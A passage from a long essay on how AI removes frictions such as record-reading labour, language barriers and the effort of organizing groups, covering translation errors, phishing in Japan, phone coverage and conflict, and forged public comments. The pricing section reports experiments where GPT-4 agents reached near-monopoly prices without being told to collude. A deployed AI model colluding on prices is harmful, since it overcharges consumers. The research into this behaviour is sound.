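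Surani and colleagues (2024), in *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*, trained an openly available language model to recognize the clauses and worked with the county to check what it found. They estimate that the model saved 86,500 hours of reading, or more than 40 years of work for one person. They also estimate that by 1950 one in four properties in the county had carried such a clause, and found that a small number of developers had written a disproportionate share. Anyone could have looked up a single deed, but finding the pattern and the companies behind it required reading all of them.

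The same holds for police files. A 2018 California law opened many records of police misconduct and use of force, but hundreds of agencies held them. In August 2025 a group of universities and newsrooms put about 1.5 million pages, from nearly 12,000 cases, into one searchable database, using AI to help organize them. The database is the kind of central summary that the Supreme Court kept from the public in Medico's case, but its records concern what officers did on duty, which is the government conduct the Court thought citizens should be able to check.

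Such searches find only what an institution wrote down and released. Officials who expect software to read everything may write less, or release so much that the important page is hard to recognize. Models also make mistakes, and a false match in a misconduct database can ruin an officer's reputation, so someone has to check the original record before publishing.

Searchable files can also expose victims. In January 2026 the US Justice Department published more than 3 million pages from its investigations of Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender with many powerful friends. Volunteers had already used AI to turn earlier scans of his emails into a searchable inbox, so the public could quickly look for politicians and executives. But the department had failed to black out some victims' names, which would once have been very hard to find among so many pages, and it had to withdraw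 several thousand documents.

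## Language barriers

In 1970 a US appeals court ruled that New York had denied a fair trial to Rogelio Negron, a farm laborer convicted of murder who spoke only Spanish. Most witnesses testified in English, and his lawyer spoke no Spanish. Twice, during recesses, an interpreter working for the prosecution spent ten to twenty minutes summarizing the testimony for him. Negron couldn't tell his lawyer when a witness got something wrong, because he didn't know what the witness had said.

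A language barrier looks like the clearest case of a harmful friction. It screens people poorly, because speaking English has little to do with whether someone is ill, poor or innocent. The best counterargument is that a difficult language also keeps out swindlers, foreign propagandists and spies.

### What people lose without the official language

About 28.5 million people in the United States had limited English in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). About half of the adults among them reported at least one language barrier in a health care setting. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) cites research showing that adults with limited English have worse control of asthma, blood sugar and blood pressure, and are three times as likely to be uninsured. Medical errors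 are also more likely to injure them. Income and immigration status probably explain some of these differences, and KFF attributes only part of them to language.

The evidence on benefits and courts is thinner. According to its *Language Assistance Services* page, the Illinois Department of Human Services offers free interpreters by phone and information in more than 100 languages, but a written translation may take at least two weeks. That is too long for an applicant who has ten days to respond to a letter requesting a missing payslip. Making applications easier doesn't remove the barrier by itself, since English speakers were overrepresented among the people who used Pennsylvania's phone help with food aid.

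### A better translator on eBay

The best measurement of what a language barrier blocks comes from online shopping. *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2018) studies eBay's introduction of its own translation software in 2014. eBay had been using Microsoft's Bing to translate searches and item titles for Latin American buyers on its US site. Bing translated "ropa femenina" as "clothes female", while the new system produced "women's clothing". Linguists accepted 84.4% of Bing's translations of the 500 most common searches and 91.4% of the new system's, so the share of rejected translations fell by almost half.

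The economists compared US sellers' exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America with their exports to countries that didn't get the new system. The two had moved together for a year before the change, then diverged. The working paper estimated a gain of 17.5 to 20.9%, but the version published in 2019 lowered the estimate to 10.9%. According to MIT News, an increase of that size is what one would expect if the world were 26% smaller.

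Sales rose most for cheap items, items with long titles, and products that differ a lot from one another, and among inexperienced buyers. This fits the cost-benefit model, because the effort of understanding a title is larger relative to the value of a $10 purchase than of a $500 one. eBay supplied the data, and at least one of the economists disclosed a relevant financial relationship. But the result held when the economists used all US exports to the same countries, online and offline, as the comparison.

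### What a wrong sentence costs

Translation errors can do more harm in medical instructions than on eBay, where a buyer might lose the price of a parcel. Khoong and colleagues (2019) checked Google Translate's translations of the instructions that emergency departments send home with patients. It translated 92% of sentences correctly into Spanish and 81% into Chinese, but 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could have caused significant harm. If errors fall independently, the chance that a six-sentence sheet contains at least one such sentence is 11% in Spanish and 39% in Chinese.

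Machine translation has improved since then, but unevenly. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* cites a more recent study in which ChatGPT and Google Translate did about as well as professionals on discharge instructions in Spanish and Portuguese, but made significantly more clinically important errors in Haitian Creole.

Doctors who don't speak the patient's language can't see these errors. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) describes how some watch the patient's face or translate the text back into English to check it. Software that scores translation quality generally helped physicians decide when to rely on a translation, but it missed the most dangerous errors. Translating back catches some of those but can also fail. If translation software leaves the English word "once" in a Spanish instruction to take a pill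 once a day, the patient may read it as the Spanish word for eleven, while the English back-translation looks correct.

Translation errors in legal settings are better documented as individual cases than as error rates. In 2018 a federal judge in Kansas threw out drug evidence because a state trooper had used Google Translate to ask a driver for permission to search his car, and the Spanish came out closer to "Can I find the car?" In 2023 the news site Rest of World reported that an Afghan woman had lost her US asylum claim because her written application didn't match what she had told officials. She had said she went through an event alone, but the application, which had gone through a translation tool, said "we" instead of "I".

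### Public services that use AI translation

Gao notes that the European Union has 24 official languages and now offers a set of AI translation tools. Canada's government has its own system, GCtranslate, for working in English and French, and is exploring Indigenous languages. US schools use translation apps to talk with parents, though Tomko (2026) calls the apps far from perfect in *6 Tips for AI Translation in Schools*.

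Whether an AI translation tool helps depends on what the person would have had without it. A parent who used to get the school's letters only in English gains from even a clumsy translation, but a patient may lose if the tool replaces a trained interpreter.

US federal policy could produce either result. A 2000 executive order directed agencies to help people with limited English use their services. In March 2025 President Trump revoked it and made English the official language. That July the Justice Department issued guidance that favored cutting nonessential multilingual services and asked agencies to consider AI translation. The National Immigration Law Center, an advocacy group, argues in *Trump Administration’s Attempts to Dismantle Language Access Do Not Erase Civil Rights* (2025) that civil rights law still protects language access. According to Maui Now's *Hirono co-sponsors bill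 to protect federal language access services* (2026), three Democratic senators have introduced a bill to protect agencies' language access requirements.

With translation software, an agency that could afford interpreters in only five languages can now offer some help in fifty, but an agency can also use the software to justify cutting its interpreters. The Haitian Creole results suggest that speakers of less common languages would lose most from such cuts, although they also have the most to gain from the software if they now get no help.

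### Did Japanese protect Japan?

Phishing messages imitate a bank or a shop to get people to enter their passwords. In The Record's *Japan orgs targeted by CoGUI phishing kit impersonating Amazon, Rakuten*, Ryan Kalember of the security company Proofpoint says that phishing in Japanese was rare for years because hackers couldn't write the language or get the manners right, and that chatbots have removed that obstacle. Proofpoint counted 172 million messages in January 2025 from one phishing kit, which it associates mainly with Chinese-speaking criminals. Proofpoint sells protection against such messages, so it has an interest in the threat sounding new.

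The yearly figures only partly support Kalember. Kato's (2026) talk for Japan's Council of Anti-Phishing, *フィッシング詐欺の現状と対策*, gives the number of phishing reports alongside losses from card fraud and online bank theft.

| Year | Phishing reports | Card fraud (billion yen) | Online bank theft (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 55,787 | 27 | 2.5 |
| 2022 | 968,832 | 44 | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 1,718,036 | 56 | 8.7 |
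| 2025 | 2,454,297 | 51 | 10.4 |

Phishing reports in Japan rose 17-fold between 2019 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT came out, and 2.5-fold in the next three years. Free machine translation could still have contributed to the earlier rise, because DeepL added Japanese in March 2020. In 2025, phishing reports rose by 43% but card fraud fell by 8%, so more phishing messages didn't always mean more theft.

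Mass phishing also never needed much Japanese. Many campaigns reuse one text and change only the brand. If a criminal pays a translator $100 for a good message and sends it to a million people, the translation costs a hundredth of a cent per person. The barrier should have mattered more in frauds that require a conversation, where someone has to speak good Japanese for as long as the victim keeps talking.

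There is some evidence that AI helps scammers overcome language barriers. Japan's National Police Agency's annual report on cyber threats, *令和７年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* (2026), describes a gang that ran a tech-support scam aimed at Japanese people, using generative AI to find targets, make fake warning pop-ups and translate into Japanese. Indian investigators arrested six suspects in India in May 2025.

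In 2025 criminals also had a new reason to target Japan. They bought shares in a thinly traded company, then used phished passwords to make other people's brokerage accounts buy the same shares at a high price. A password alone was enough to trade. Unauthorized trades that year came to about 741 billion yen.

Phishing reports then fell sharply in February 2026, after networks of hijacked devices that criminals had used to send mail were disabled. The June total was 72,370, about a third of the monthly average for 2025, according to emailexpert's *Japan’s anti-phishing council ties June surge to hijacked ISP mailboxes* (2026). Writing Japanese was no harder in June than in January, so the number of machines available to send the messages must have mattered a great deal.

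MLex's *Japan ransomware cases, internet-enabled fraud losses hit records* (2026) reports that Japan's total losses from internet-enabled fraud rose 45% from a year earlier in the first half of 2026, to 176 billion yen. The figure doesn't separate losses to foreign gangs from losses to Japanese ones, which had no language barrier to overcome.

I think the barrier slowed foreign criminals down, since Kalember's account makes sense and the Indian case fits it. But we can't tell from the Japanese figures how much it protected people, because sending networks, weak passwords and the kinds of theft also changed in those years.

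### Finnish, Danish and isiZulu

Finland's cyber security agency has also noticed better scams, and warns that criminals can easily use AI to polish a translated message into fluent Finnish (NCSC-FI, 2025). Finns lost €62.9 million to fraud in 2024, or about €11 per person, and banks stopped another €44.3 million. These figures cover a single year and all kinds of fraud, so they don't show whether the Finnish language protected people better before AI.

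Fraud losses vary among other countries with small languages. Daily Baltic's *AI helps cybercriminals target victims more precisely* (2026) describes a survey of 22,200 people in 15 European countries, in which Denmark, Switzerland and Belgium had some of the highest average losses from fraud. Estonia, whose language has far fewer speakers than Danish, had relatively low losses. Danes are richer than Estonians, which may affect losses more than language does.

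In South Africa, language still partly protects people from scammers because language models do much worse in African languages than in English. Gibson (2026), in *What scammers still can't fake in isiZulu*, reports advice from Anna Collard of KnowBe4, a security training company. She suggests that people who get a call from someone claiming to be their bank switch to their home language and see whether the caller can follow. Collard expects this defense to weaken every year, and it doesn't work against a Johannesburg scam center that employs isiZulu speakers. Customers also have to make the switch themselves, because South African banks and government offices work in English, as do the scammers who imitate them.

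Models' weakness in some languages also excludes the people who speak them. A chatbot that can't write a convincing scam in isiZulu can't reliably explain a letter from the benefits office in it either. Better translation will make both possible, and it will help most where people now have to deal with the state in a second language.

### Propaganda and wiretaps

There is little evidence that small languages kept out foreign propaganda. The Russian state outlet Sputnik opened services in Danish, Finnish, Norwegian and Swedish in 2015 and closed them within a year. The cost of separate writers for four small audiences may explain the closures, but the sites may simply have failed to attract readers. Translation software would make such services much cheaper to keep open. Ukraine has also benefited from this change. President Zelenskyy has used a Ukrainian AI company to dub his speeches into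 more than 20 languages.

There is better evidence that language limited surveillance. In 2004 the US Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had not translated more than 120,000 hours of terrorism-related recordings. Listening to them once would have taken 60 linguists a full year, at 2,000 hours each. The backlog shielded both the innocent people and any plotters whose calls the FBI had recorded. Software that transcribes and translates calls removes this delay, so their protection now depends on the law about whose calls the FBI may record.

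### What an interpreter does besides translating

A medical interpreter who notices that a patient is nodding without understanding may interrupt to say so, or may explain that a word means something different where the patient grew up. Court interpreters may not give advice or add explanations, but they can tell the judge that a question is ambiguous, that they misheard a witness or that they need a break. An interpreter at a police interview could later testify that the police misrepresented a confession.

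Older translation software could do none of this, but a chatbot can do some of it. It can explain what "taper the dose" means, and the patient can ask again at any hour. It could also warn both sides when it is unsure of a phrase, although the medical studies suggest that automatic quality checks miss some of the worst errors. But it has no authority to stop a hearing, and the agency that chose it can configure it or switch it off.

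Some people would still prefer translation software to a human interpreter. A refugee may fear that an interpreter from his own country will report him to its government, and in a small immigrant community the interpreter may know the patient's family. When there is no interpreter, a child often has to interpret, and she may have to tell her mother about a cancer diagnosis.

A phone that translated every sentence would have helped Negron understand far more of his trial than the two short summaries he received. He would still have needed someone to tell the judge when the phone mistranslated a sentence.

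## The difficulty of organizing groups

People who share a language can still fail to act together. For example, 100 tenants might each lose $200 a year because of faulty heating in their building. A lawyer would charge $5,000 to force the landlord to fix it, so the tenants would together gain $15,000 in the first year. But someone has to knock on 100 doors, agree on who pays what, collect the money and chase the people who are late. At half an hour per tenant, the organizer would spend 50 hours on a problem that costs her $200 a year.

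Transaction costs are the effort of finding partners, bargaining with them and checking up on them. Ronald Coase used them in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) to explain why companies exist, since hiring an employee once is often cheaper than finding and haggling with a contractor for every task. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he argued that without these costs, a factory and its neighbors would reach an efficient deal over the smoke whichever side the law favored. In practice, neighbors have to find one another and negotiate, so many worthwhile deals never happen.

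In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson described an obstacle that remains even when communication takes no effort. A tenant who pays nothing still gets the heating, so each tenant has a reason to let the others pay, which is called free riding. Olson concluded that small groups with a lot at stake per member organize more easily than large groups with little at stake per member. For example, three fuel companies can reach an agreement more easily than a million drivers can.

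An AI agent could message all 100 tenants in one evening, each in their own language, and collect pledges that take effect only if 60 people sign. That would save most of the organizer's 50 hours, and nobody would have to fear being the only one to pay. With 60 signers, each would pay $83, but a tenant who expects 60 others to sign can still save that money by staying out.

The same difficulties hold back people whose plans would hurt others. Conspirators have to find partners without being reported, split the proceeds and watch for cheats, and they can't ask a court to enforce the deal.

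### Mobile phones and armed groups

Mobile phones made it easier to organize groups before AI did, especially in parts of Africa that had never had landlines. Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013) argue in *Technology and Collective Action* that phones help rebel leaders coordinate attacks and keep track of members who might otherwise free ride. They divided the continent into 10,674 squares, each about 55 km across, and compared phone coverage in 2007 with deadly organized violence in 2008. An average square without coverage had about a 1% chance of violence. Coverage raised that by about half a percentage point, or by one to three points in models that allowed for differences between countries.

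Pierskalla and Hollenbach's violence data came largely from news reports, and phones also help news get out. They thought this mattered little because they counted only events with at least one death. Weidmann (2015) tested for this bias in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, using a military record of nearly all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. Attacks in areas with phone coverage were more likely to reach the international press. Press reports made it look as if phones increased violence, but the military record showed no effect.

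He also proposed a test for places that have no such record. An attack that kills 20 people makes the news with or without phones. If phones only improve reporting, their apparent effect should be smaller for deadlier attacks, and in the African data it was. In the appendix to their reply, Hollenbach and Pierskalla report the same pattern when they rank events by the highest estimate of deaths. Some of the African increase may be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the original figures suggest.

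Shapiro and Weidmann (2015) found the opposite effect in Iraq in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, which used the military's attack reports. Fewer than 10% of Iraqis lived in areas with mobile phone coverage at the start of 2004, and five years later the largest operator alone had more than 10 million subscribers. When a district gained about two extra towers in a month, attacks the next month were about 10% below average, but the effect faded after about two months.

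The phone company might have been building towers where the fighting was about to ease anyway, so Shapiro and Weidmann compared towers that brought a signal to a new area with towers that only added capacity. Attacks fell by about 40% of their average level around the new-signal towers, with no comparable drop around the others. Roadside bombs declined most clearly, even though insurgents can use a phone to set one off. Attacks also fell in a ring just outside the new coverage, so the insurgents don't seem to have moved to neighboring areas.

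### Why the effects differed

Phones also let residents report insurgents privately from home. In Baghdad in 2004, the authorities advertised a tip line as a way to "fight the war in secret." Insurgents in Iraq apparently didn't see the danger. They attacked water and electricity networks but spared the phone network, and they threatened companies that were slow to put up towers. The Taliban ordered phone companies in Afghanistan to switch off their towers at night so that villagers couldn't call in tips.

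Shapiro and Siegel put both effects into one model in *Coordination and security*. The chance that the government ends up in control of an area is

*p* = γ(*i* + *e*),

where *i* is the information that residents volunteer, *e* is what the government gathers by other means, such as tapping calls, and γ is its ability to act on what it knows. Suppose phones raise *i* + *e* from 0.3 to 0.6. If γ is 0.9, the government's chance of control rises from 27% to 54%. If γ is 0.1, it rises from 3% to 6%, while the rebels get the same help with coordination in both places.

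In the model, rebels keep violence just below the level at which the community would start informing on them. Phones make informing safer, which lowers that level, so rebels commit less violence even if residents make few calls.

Iraq had a large American force that could raid a house within hours of a tip, and many African governments had no comparable force. This would explain why phones reduced violence in Iraq and increased it in Africa. But Weidmann's results leave some doubt about whether phones increased violence much in Africa.

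The evidence on protest is stronger. In *Liberation Technology* (2020), Manacorda and Tesei studied phone coverage and protests across Africa from 1998 to 2012. Lightning damages phone equipment, so stormy places got coverage more slowly for non-political reasons. They used this to separate the effect of phones from the effects of wealth and city life. According to their summary in Microeconomic Insights, when economic growth fell by about 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23% more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none. Phones made no difference to protests when the economy was doing well.

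Most of the protest data here also came from news reports, but surveys that asked people whether they had protested gave similar results. Better reporting can't explain the survey results. The effect was strongest in undemocratic countries where the state controlled the media. People still needed a reason to protest, but phones made it easier to take part.

### Petrol stations that stop competing

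The public is better off when sellers find it hard to cooperate on prices. Suppose two petrol stations each earn $100 a day if both charge a high price and $60 a day if they compete. A station that secretly undercuts the other earns $180 a day until its rival reacts. If the rival takes a week to notice, the undercutter gains 7 × $80 = $560, which is more than the $400 it loses in a ten-day price war afterwards. If the rival's software matches the cut within an hour, the undercutter gains only about $3, less than the $40 it would lose in a one-day price war, so prices can stay high without the stations ever communicating.

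Germany makes gas stations disclose their prices, which helps drivers compare them but also lets software track every competitor. Pricing software that learns from its own results became widely available there in 2017. No published list showed which stations bought it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for sudden changes in behavior, such as more price changes per day or faster reactions to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such markers shifted within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017. Because a station might adopt software for reasons that also affect its profits, they used adoption by the rest of its brand to predict whether it adopted.

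Two of the economists, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarize the results in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Adopting algorithmic pricing raised margins, the gap between a station's price and its costs, by about 15% on average. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and the increase was almost 40%. For a station with a margin of 8 cents a liter, an increase of that size would add about €1.60 to the price of 50 liters.

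Software can also raise profits without coordination between sellers, by predicting demand better. But better predictions should have helped stations without local rivals too, and the published study found no increase there. Where every station had adopted the software, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The economists had to infer which stations used the software, and they can't tell whether competing stations bought the same product, which affects what a regulator should do.

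### Pricing by language model

Older pricing software needs long and costly training before it learns to keep prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models need such training. Two copies of GPT-4 each set the price of one product for 300 rounds. Each saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. The instructions told each copy to maximize long-run profit, but didn't mention cooperation or say that the competitor was a computer. The copies could communicate only through prices.

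With costs of $1 per unit, two competing firms in this market would each charge about $1.47 and together sell 94 units. A single owner of both would charge about $1.92 and sell 73 units, raising profit per product from $22 to $34. The agents charged more than competing firms would under both sets of instructions, each tested in 21 runs. When told to avoid anything that undermined profitability, they earned profits close to a monopolist's. When reminded that a lower price usually sells more, they charged and earned less, though still more than competing firms would.

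Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plan with a line about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Because nothing else had changed, this is good evidence that the new plan caused the increase.

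The main results also held with GPT-5.2 and when the two firms used different pricing agents. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports a related pattern, in which agents divided up a market with several products. In real markets, unlike in these experiments, a new seller can enter and undercut everyone. But companies are already using such tools. Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, China's largest second-hand marketplace, without accusing any of them of collusion.

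### What competition law can reach

Competition law mostly punishes agreements. When four managers fix prices in a hotel room, any of them can confess, and there are probably some emails. Clark and Ershov point out that in most countries, companies don't break the law if they separately buy pricing software and end up with high prices without communicating.

Courts can act more easily when competitors feed private data to one company that advises them all. More than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 accused RealPage, which makes software for setting rents, of coordinating landlords this way. The US Justice Department also sued, and in November 2025 it proposed a settlement that would restrict how the software uses landlords' private data. New York banned landlords from coordinating rents through software in October 2025, and California passed a broader law on shared pricing algorithms the same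 month. A similar suit against Las Vegas hotels failed. In August 2025 an appeals court held that the hotels' separate decisions to license the same software did not by themselves restrain trade.

None of this clearly covers two agents that reach high prices on their own. Some economists propose that regulators inspect the software's pricing rules instead of searching for an agreement, or test the software in simulated markets before companies use it. A rule that instantly matches every price cut would be an obvious target, but competitive shops also match their rivals' lower prices. Fish and colleagues note that a language model has no pricing rule to inspect, and that a harmless-looking phrase in its instructions can change the prices it sets. They quote a 2026 speech by Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

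### Forged crowds

A million letters to a government agency used to show that someone had organized a lot of people, or at least had paid for the postage. In 2017, fake comments on net neutrality imitated that kind of organization. A broadband industry group was behind many of them. It had hired marketing firms to recruit real supporters, but the New York attorney general found that nearly all of these firms had faked people's consent. A student who supported net neutrality also submitted fake comments, using made-up names.

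Ordinary software could already send millions of comments, so AI's main contribution is to make them harder to recognize as fake. In 2017 the data scientist Jeff Kao identified more than a million suspicious comments because they all followed one template with synonyms swapped. Two years later Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Medicaid in Idaho, and they made up more than half of the comments the government received. People he asked to pick out the fakes did no better than chance. Weiss told the agency and withdrew the comments.

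US agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments in comments, not count them like votes, so forged comments don't decide a rule directly. But a forger with a language model can now submit a thousand different arguments, and staff must read them, just as they must read a surge of genuine requests. Forgery also hurts real groups, because a busy official may not be able to tell 1,000 tenants' union members who wrote in with a chatbot's help from one person who invented 1,000 tenants.

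### Agents that search and bargain for people

Economists expect AI agents to help ordinary buyers mainly by making it easier to compare offers. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that sellers should compete harder when an agent compares every offer. Agents might also help lower petrol prices, since a station that cuts its price would gain more customers if every driver's agent sent her to the cheapest pump. But the station still has little reason to cut its price if a rival matches the cut within minutes.

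An agent can also misunderstand what its owner wants. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which people search for a partner, such as a spouse or a colleague, by sending out AI copies of themselves. The copies can search among an unlimited number of candidates, but each represents its owner with small errors. When many qualities matter, the errors add up, and people do better by meeting just two candidates in person. Errors matter less for a product with few relevant features, such as a tank of petrol.

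AI agents can also prevent deals that would benefit both sides. A negotiator who cares less about reaching a deal than you do can often get you better terms, and an AI agent's owner can make it as stubborn as they like. Suppose an apartment is worth $1,600 a month to a tenant, and the landlord would accept as little as $1,400. The tenant tells her agent never to go above $1,450, and the landlord tells his never to go below $1,550. The apartment stays empty, although any rent between $1,400 and $1,600 would have suited both of them.

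Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations. Hadfield and Koh cite one experiment in which language models bargained roughly as theory predicts, and another in which some agents could get much better deals than others. If better agents cost more, a landlord with 500 apartments can spread the cost much more easily than a tenant can. In a simulated marketplace that Microsoft researchers released in November 2025, customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly helped a seller far more than having a better product did.

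The tenants also wouldn't gain the strength of a group by sending 100 separate agents to bargain with the landlord. They would still have to act together, which is illegal for some groups. In the US, for example, freelancers such as independent translators generally may not agree on a minimum price, whether at a meeting or through their agents.

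## How to tell a protective friction from a harmful one

The effort of organizing a group stops tenants from suing their landlord together, but it also stops petrol stations from colluding to keep prices high. Because the same kind of friction can harm people in one case and protect them in another, sorting frictions by kind doesn't work. Anyone deciding whether to let AI remove a friction has to examine the particular case, and three writers have proposed questions to ask.

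### Surden, Mowshowitz and Sunstein

Surden's three questions are what cost a new technology reduces, what unwanted conduct that cost has been holding back, and what else could hold back that conduct while leaving people free to use the technology in other ways. For example, two soda cans of the same brand carry the same bar code, but an RFID chip could give each can its own number, so someone who found an empty one could link it to the buyer. Lawmakers could ban that kind of tracing or require encrypted chips, and warehouses could still use the chips to find lost stock.

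On the last question, he would restrict only conduct known to be undesirable, a rule he calls "least constraint," because nobody can predict which uses of a new technology will prove most valuable. This rule works for soda cans, where lawmakers can correct a mistake later, but it is riskier where the first serious abuse might be impossible to undo.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, starts from the activity instead. He puts activities on a scale that runs from automatic, through legal and easy, then legal but annoying, up to physically impossible. By default he wants less friction. He lists five situations in which a friction is "load bearing," so that removing it can break something:

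- The activity harms other people.
- People could exploit an offer at scale, such as a shop's generous return policy.
- The effort is itself the message, as with a handwritten thank-you note.
- The activity uses up something scarce, such as an employer's time.
- Easing one option while its rivals stay difficult tilts the choice between them.

Mowshowitz's main example is sports gambling in the United States, which was legal but annoying until people could bet through phone apps that were advertised during games. Participation rose sharply, and he calls the change a mistake, though he would still let people bet at physical locations. He also ranks frictions by how much they waste. An hour on hold wastes more than a fee does, because the fee at least goes to someone. But a fee can be worse for people who can't pay it, such as the German claimant who can't find €50 for a court fee and might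 prefer an hour on hold.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, uses the word "sludge" for excessive or unjustified friction. He wants governments and companies to run regular sludge audits, adding up the forms, hours and waiting that a process requires and deciding what to cut. An auditor would have quickly spotted Michigan's 11-step expungement process. Stanford researchers now also use the word for obsolete laws, according to Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026).

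Audits can miss protective frictions in two ways. Applicants' hours are easy to count, but unattempted fraud leaves no record, so an auditor who counts only what is visible will recommend cutting nearly everything. Auditors also look for burdens that someone wrote down, and nobody would have listed the trip to the Hamilton County courthouse as a privacy protection.

### Six questions

These guides and the evidence on the five frictions suggest six questions.

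| Question | Suggests a protective friction | Suggests a harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| Whose act does it make costly? | A strong party's, such as a police force or a lender | A weak party's, such as a patient or a claimant |
| Does the cost grow with the number of targets? | Yes, each new target costs as much as the last | No, a large operator pays once and spreads the cost |
| Who gives up because of it? | Mostly abusers | Mostly people with a good claim |
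| Does another safeguard do the same work? | No | Yes |
| Would anyone notice its loss, and could they reverse it? | The loss would be silent or permanent | People would notice and could restore it |
| Does AI lower the cost equally for both sides? | No, the side it restrains gains more | Yes, or the weaker side gains more |

A friction is more likely to be protective if it hinders the powerful, who can do more damage with each act, and harmful if it hinders the weak, who have fewer ways around an obstacle. But this is only a presumption. The thieves who read Ohio's traffic tickets weren't powerful, and the friction that slowed them was still protective.

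A friction that recurs with every target burdens someone who acts once much less than someone who acts many times. An identity check that takes an honest applicant ten minutes would have taken the man who filed about 250 unemployment claims more than 41 hours. By contrast, a scammer has to translate a phishing message only once, however many people receive it.

The best way to learn who gives up because of a friction, and not just how many, is to remove it for some people and see how the newcomers fare. Phone help did this for food aid in Pennsylvania, and most of the newcomers turned out to qualify.

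It's worth checking whether AI weakens both safeguards before treating one as a backup for the other. For example, one person with a chatbot can forge a payslip and a signed letter from an employer in the same afternoon, so the second document may add little evidence.

A loss that people don't notice right away deserves more caution than one they do, even when it harms each person less. When Fresno automated its water fines, residents complained at once and the city went back to using inspectors. Cynthia Lambert learned that her details had been exposed only after a thief had used them, and nobody could make them private again.

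AI may help both sides in a dispute and still leave them unequal. Mowshowitz expects it to make lawsuits easier to defend as well as to file, but he calls this a highly incomplete solution. A debt buyer's software can file suits without anyone's attention, but the debtor still has to attend to a suit to answer it.

### A long form and a short check

When a program has enough cases to count, you can estimate whether a friction is worth its cost. Suppose a benefit has 50,000 applicants a year, and the agency can require either a two-hour form or a ten-minute identity check. Each fraud costs $5,000, each rightful claim is worth $1,500, and an hour of an applicant's time is worth $20.

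| | Long form | Identity check |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds prevented | 1,000, saving $5,000,000 | 900, saving $4,500,000 |
| Rightful claims deterred | 4,000, losing $6,000,000 | 500, losing $750,000 |
| Applicants' time | $2,000,000 | $167,000 |
| Net result | **−$3,000,000** | **+$3,583,000** |

The form prevents more fraud, so an agency that reported only fraud would choose it. But the form would break even only if it deterred at most 2,000 rightful claims.

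If the agency already had the identity check, and the check caught 900 of the same 1,000 frauds, the form could catch at most 100 more. That would save at most $500,000 and take up $2 million of applicants' time, so the form would cost more than it saved even if it deterred nobody with a valid claim.

The calculation depends on a judgment about who should have the money. When an eligible person gives up, the table counts the full $1,500 as a loss because the law entitles that person to it. Someone might object that nothing is lost, since taxpayers keep the money. If you count only half of the $1,500 as a loss, the form breaks exactly even, while the identity check still comes out almost $4 million ahead.

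Now suppose a chatbot cuts the time for the form to 12 minutes for honest and dishonest applicants alike. Only 100 fraudsters and 500 rightful claimants still give up. The net loss from the form shrinks from $3 million to $450,000, so the public is better off by $2.55 million. But the agency now pays $4.5 million more to fraudsters and $5.25 million more to people who were entitled to the money. Its spending rises by $9.75 million, and its managers may see only a surge in claims and conclude that the form should be harder.

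### When the abuse is rare and very large

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false and didn't pass it up the chain of command, although his orders required him to. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) uses him as an example of the moral courage that institutions lose when software replaces the people who make decisions. Almost all the value of having a person in Petrov's job came from that one night, and no one could have estimated it from the nights before.

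Suppose letting officials question orders costs a government $10 million a year in delays but sometimes prevents a disaster that would cost $50 billion. The practice pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of the disaster by at least 1 in 5,000. The government can't tell from experience whether it does. If the yearly chance without the practice were 1 in 1,000, there would be a 97% chance of no disaster in thirty years. Even if the yearly chance were 1 in 100, there would be a 74% chance of no disaster in that time. A benefits agency sees hundreds of frauds a year and can adjust its checks, but a defense ministry may get no feedback until a disaster happens.

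The $50 billion is also an invented figure. After a successful coup, the people who could have repaired the mistake may be in prison. Here it makes more sense to ask whether the chance could plausibly exceed the break-even figure than to estimate the chance itself. If each of 150 countries had a 1 in 5,000 chance of a coup attempt each year, the world would see one about every 33 years. Powell and Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010. Stable democracies rarely have them, so the count doesn't give the chance for any one stable democracy, but it does show that 1 in 5,000 is a low threshold.

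This kind of reasoning could defend any friction, since anyone can imagine a catastrophe that some form or delay might prevent. A reasonable limit is to require a friction's defenders to describe the abuse step by step and identify the step that only that friction blocks. Colonel Kim Moon-sang's airspace clearance in Seoul meets that requirement, because the helicopters couldn't fly to the National Assembly without it. Michigan's fingerprinting doesn't meet it, because a judge still decided every application.

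### Five easier cases

| Friction | Case | What decides it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | Following a suspect with a team of agents | It restrains the police, costs as much again for each new suspect, and people rarely learn that someone tracked them | Protective |
| Paperwork | Crowded offices for disability claims | The burden falls on sick people, most of those who gave up would have succeeded, and medical examiners screen claims anyway | Harmful |
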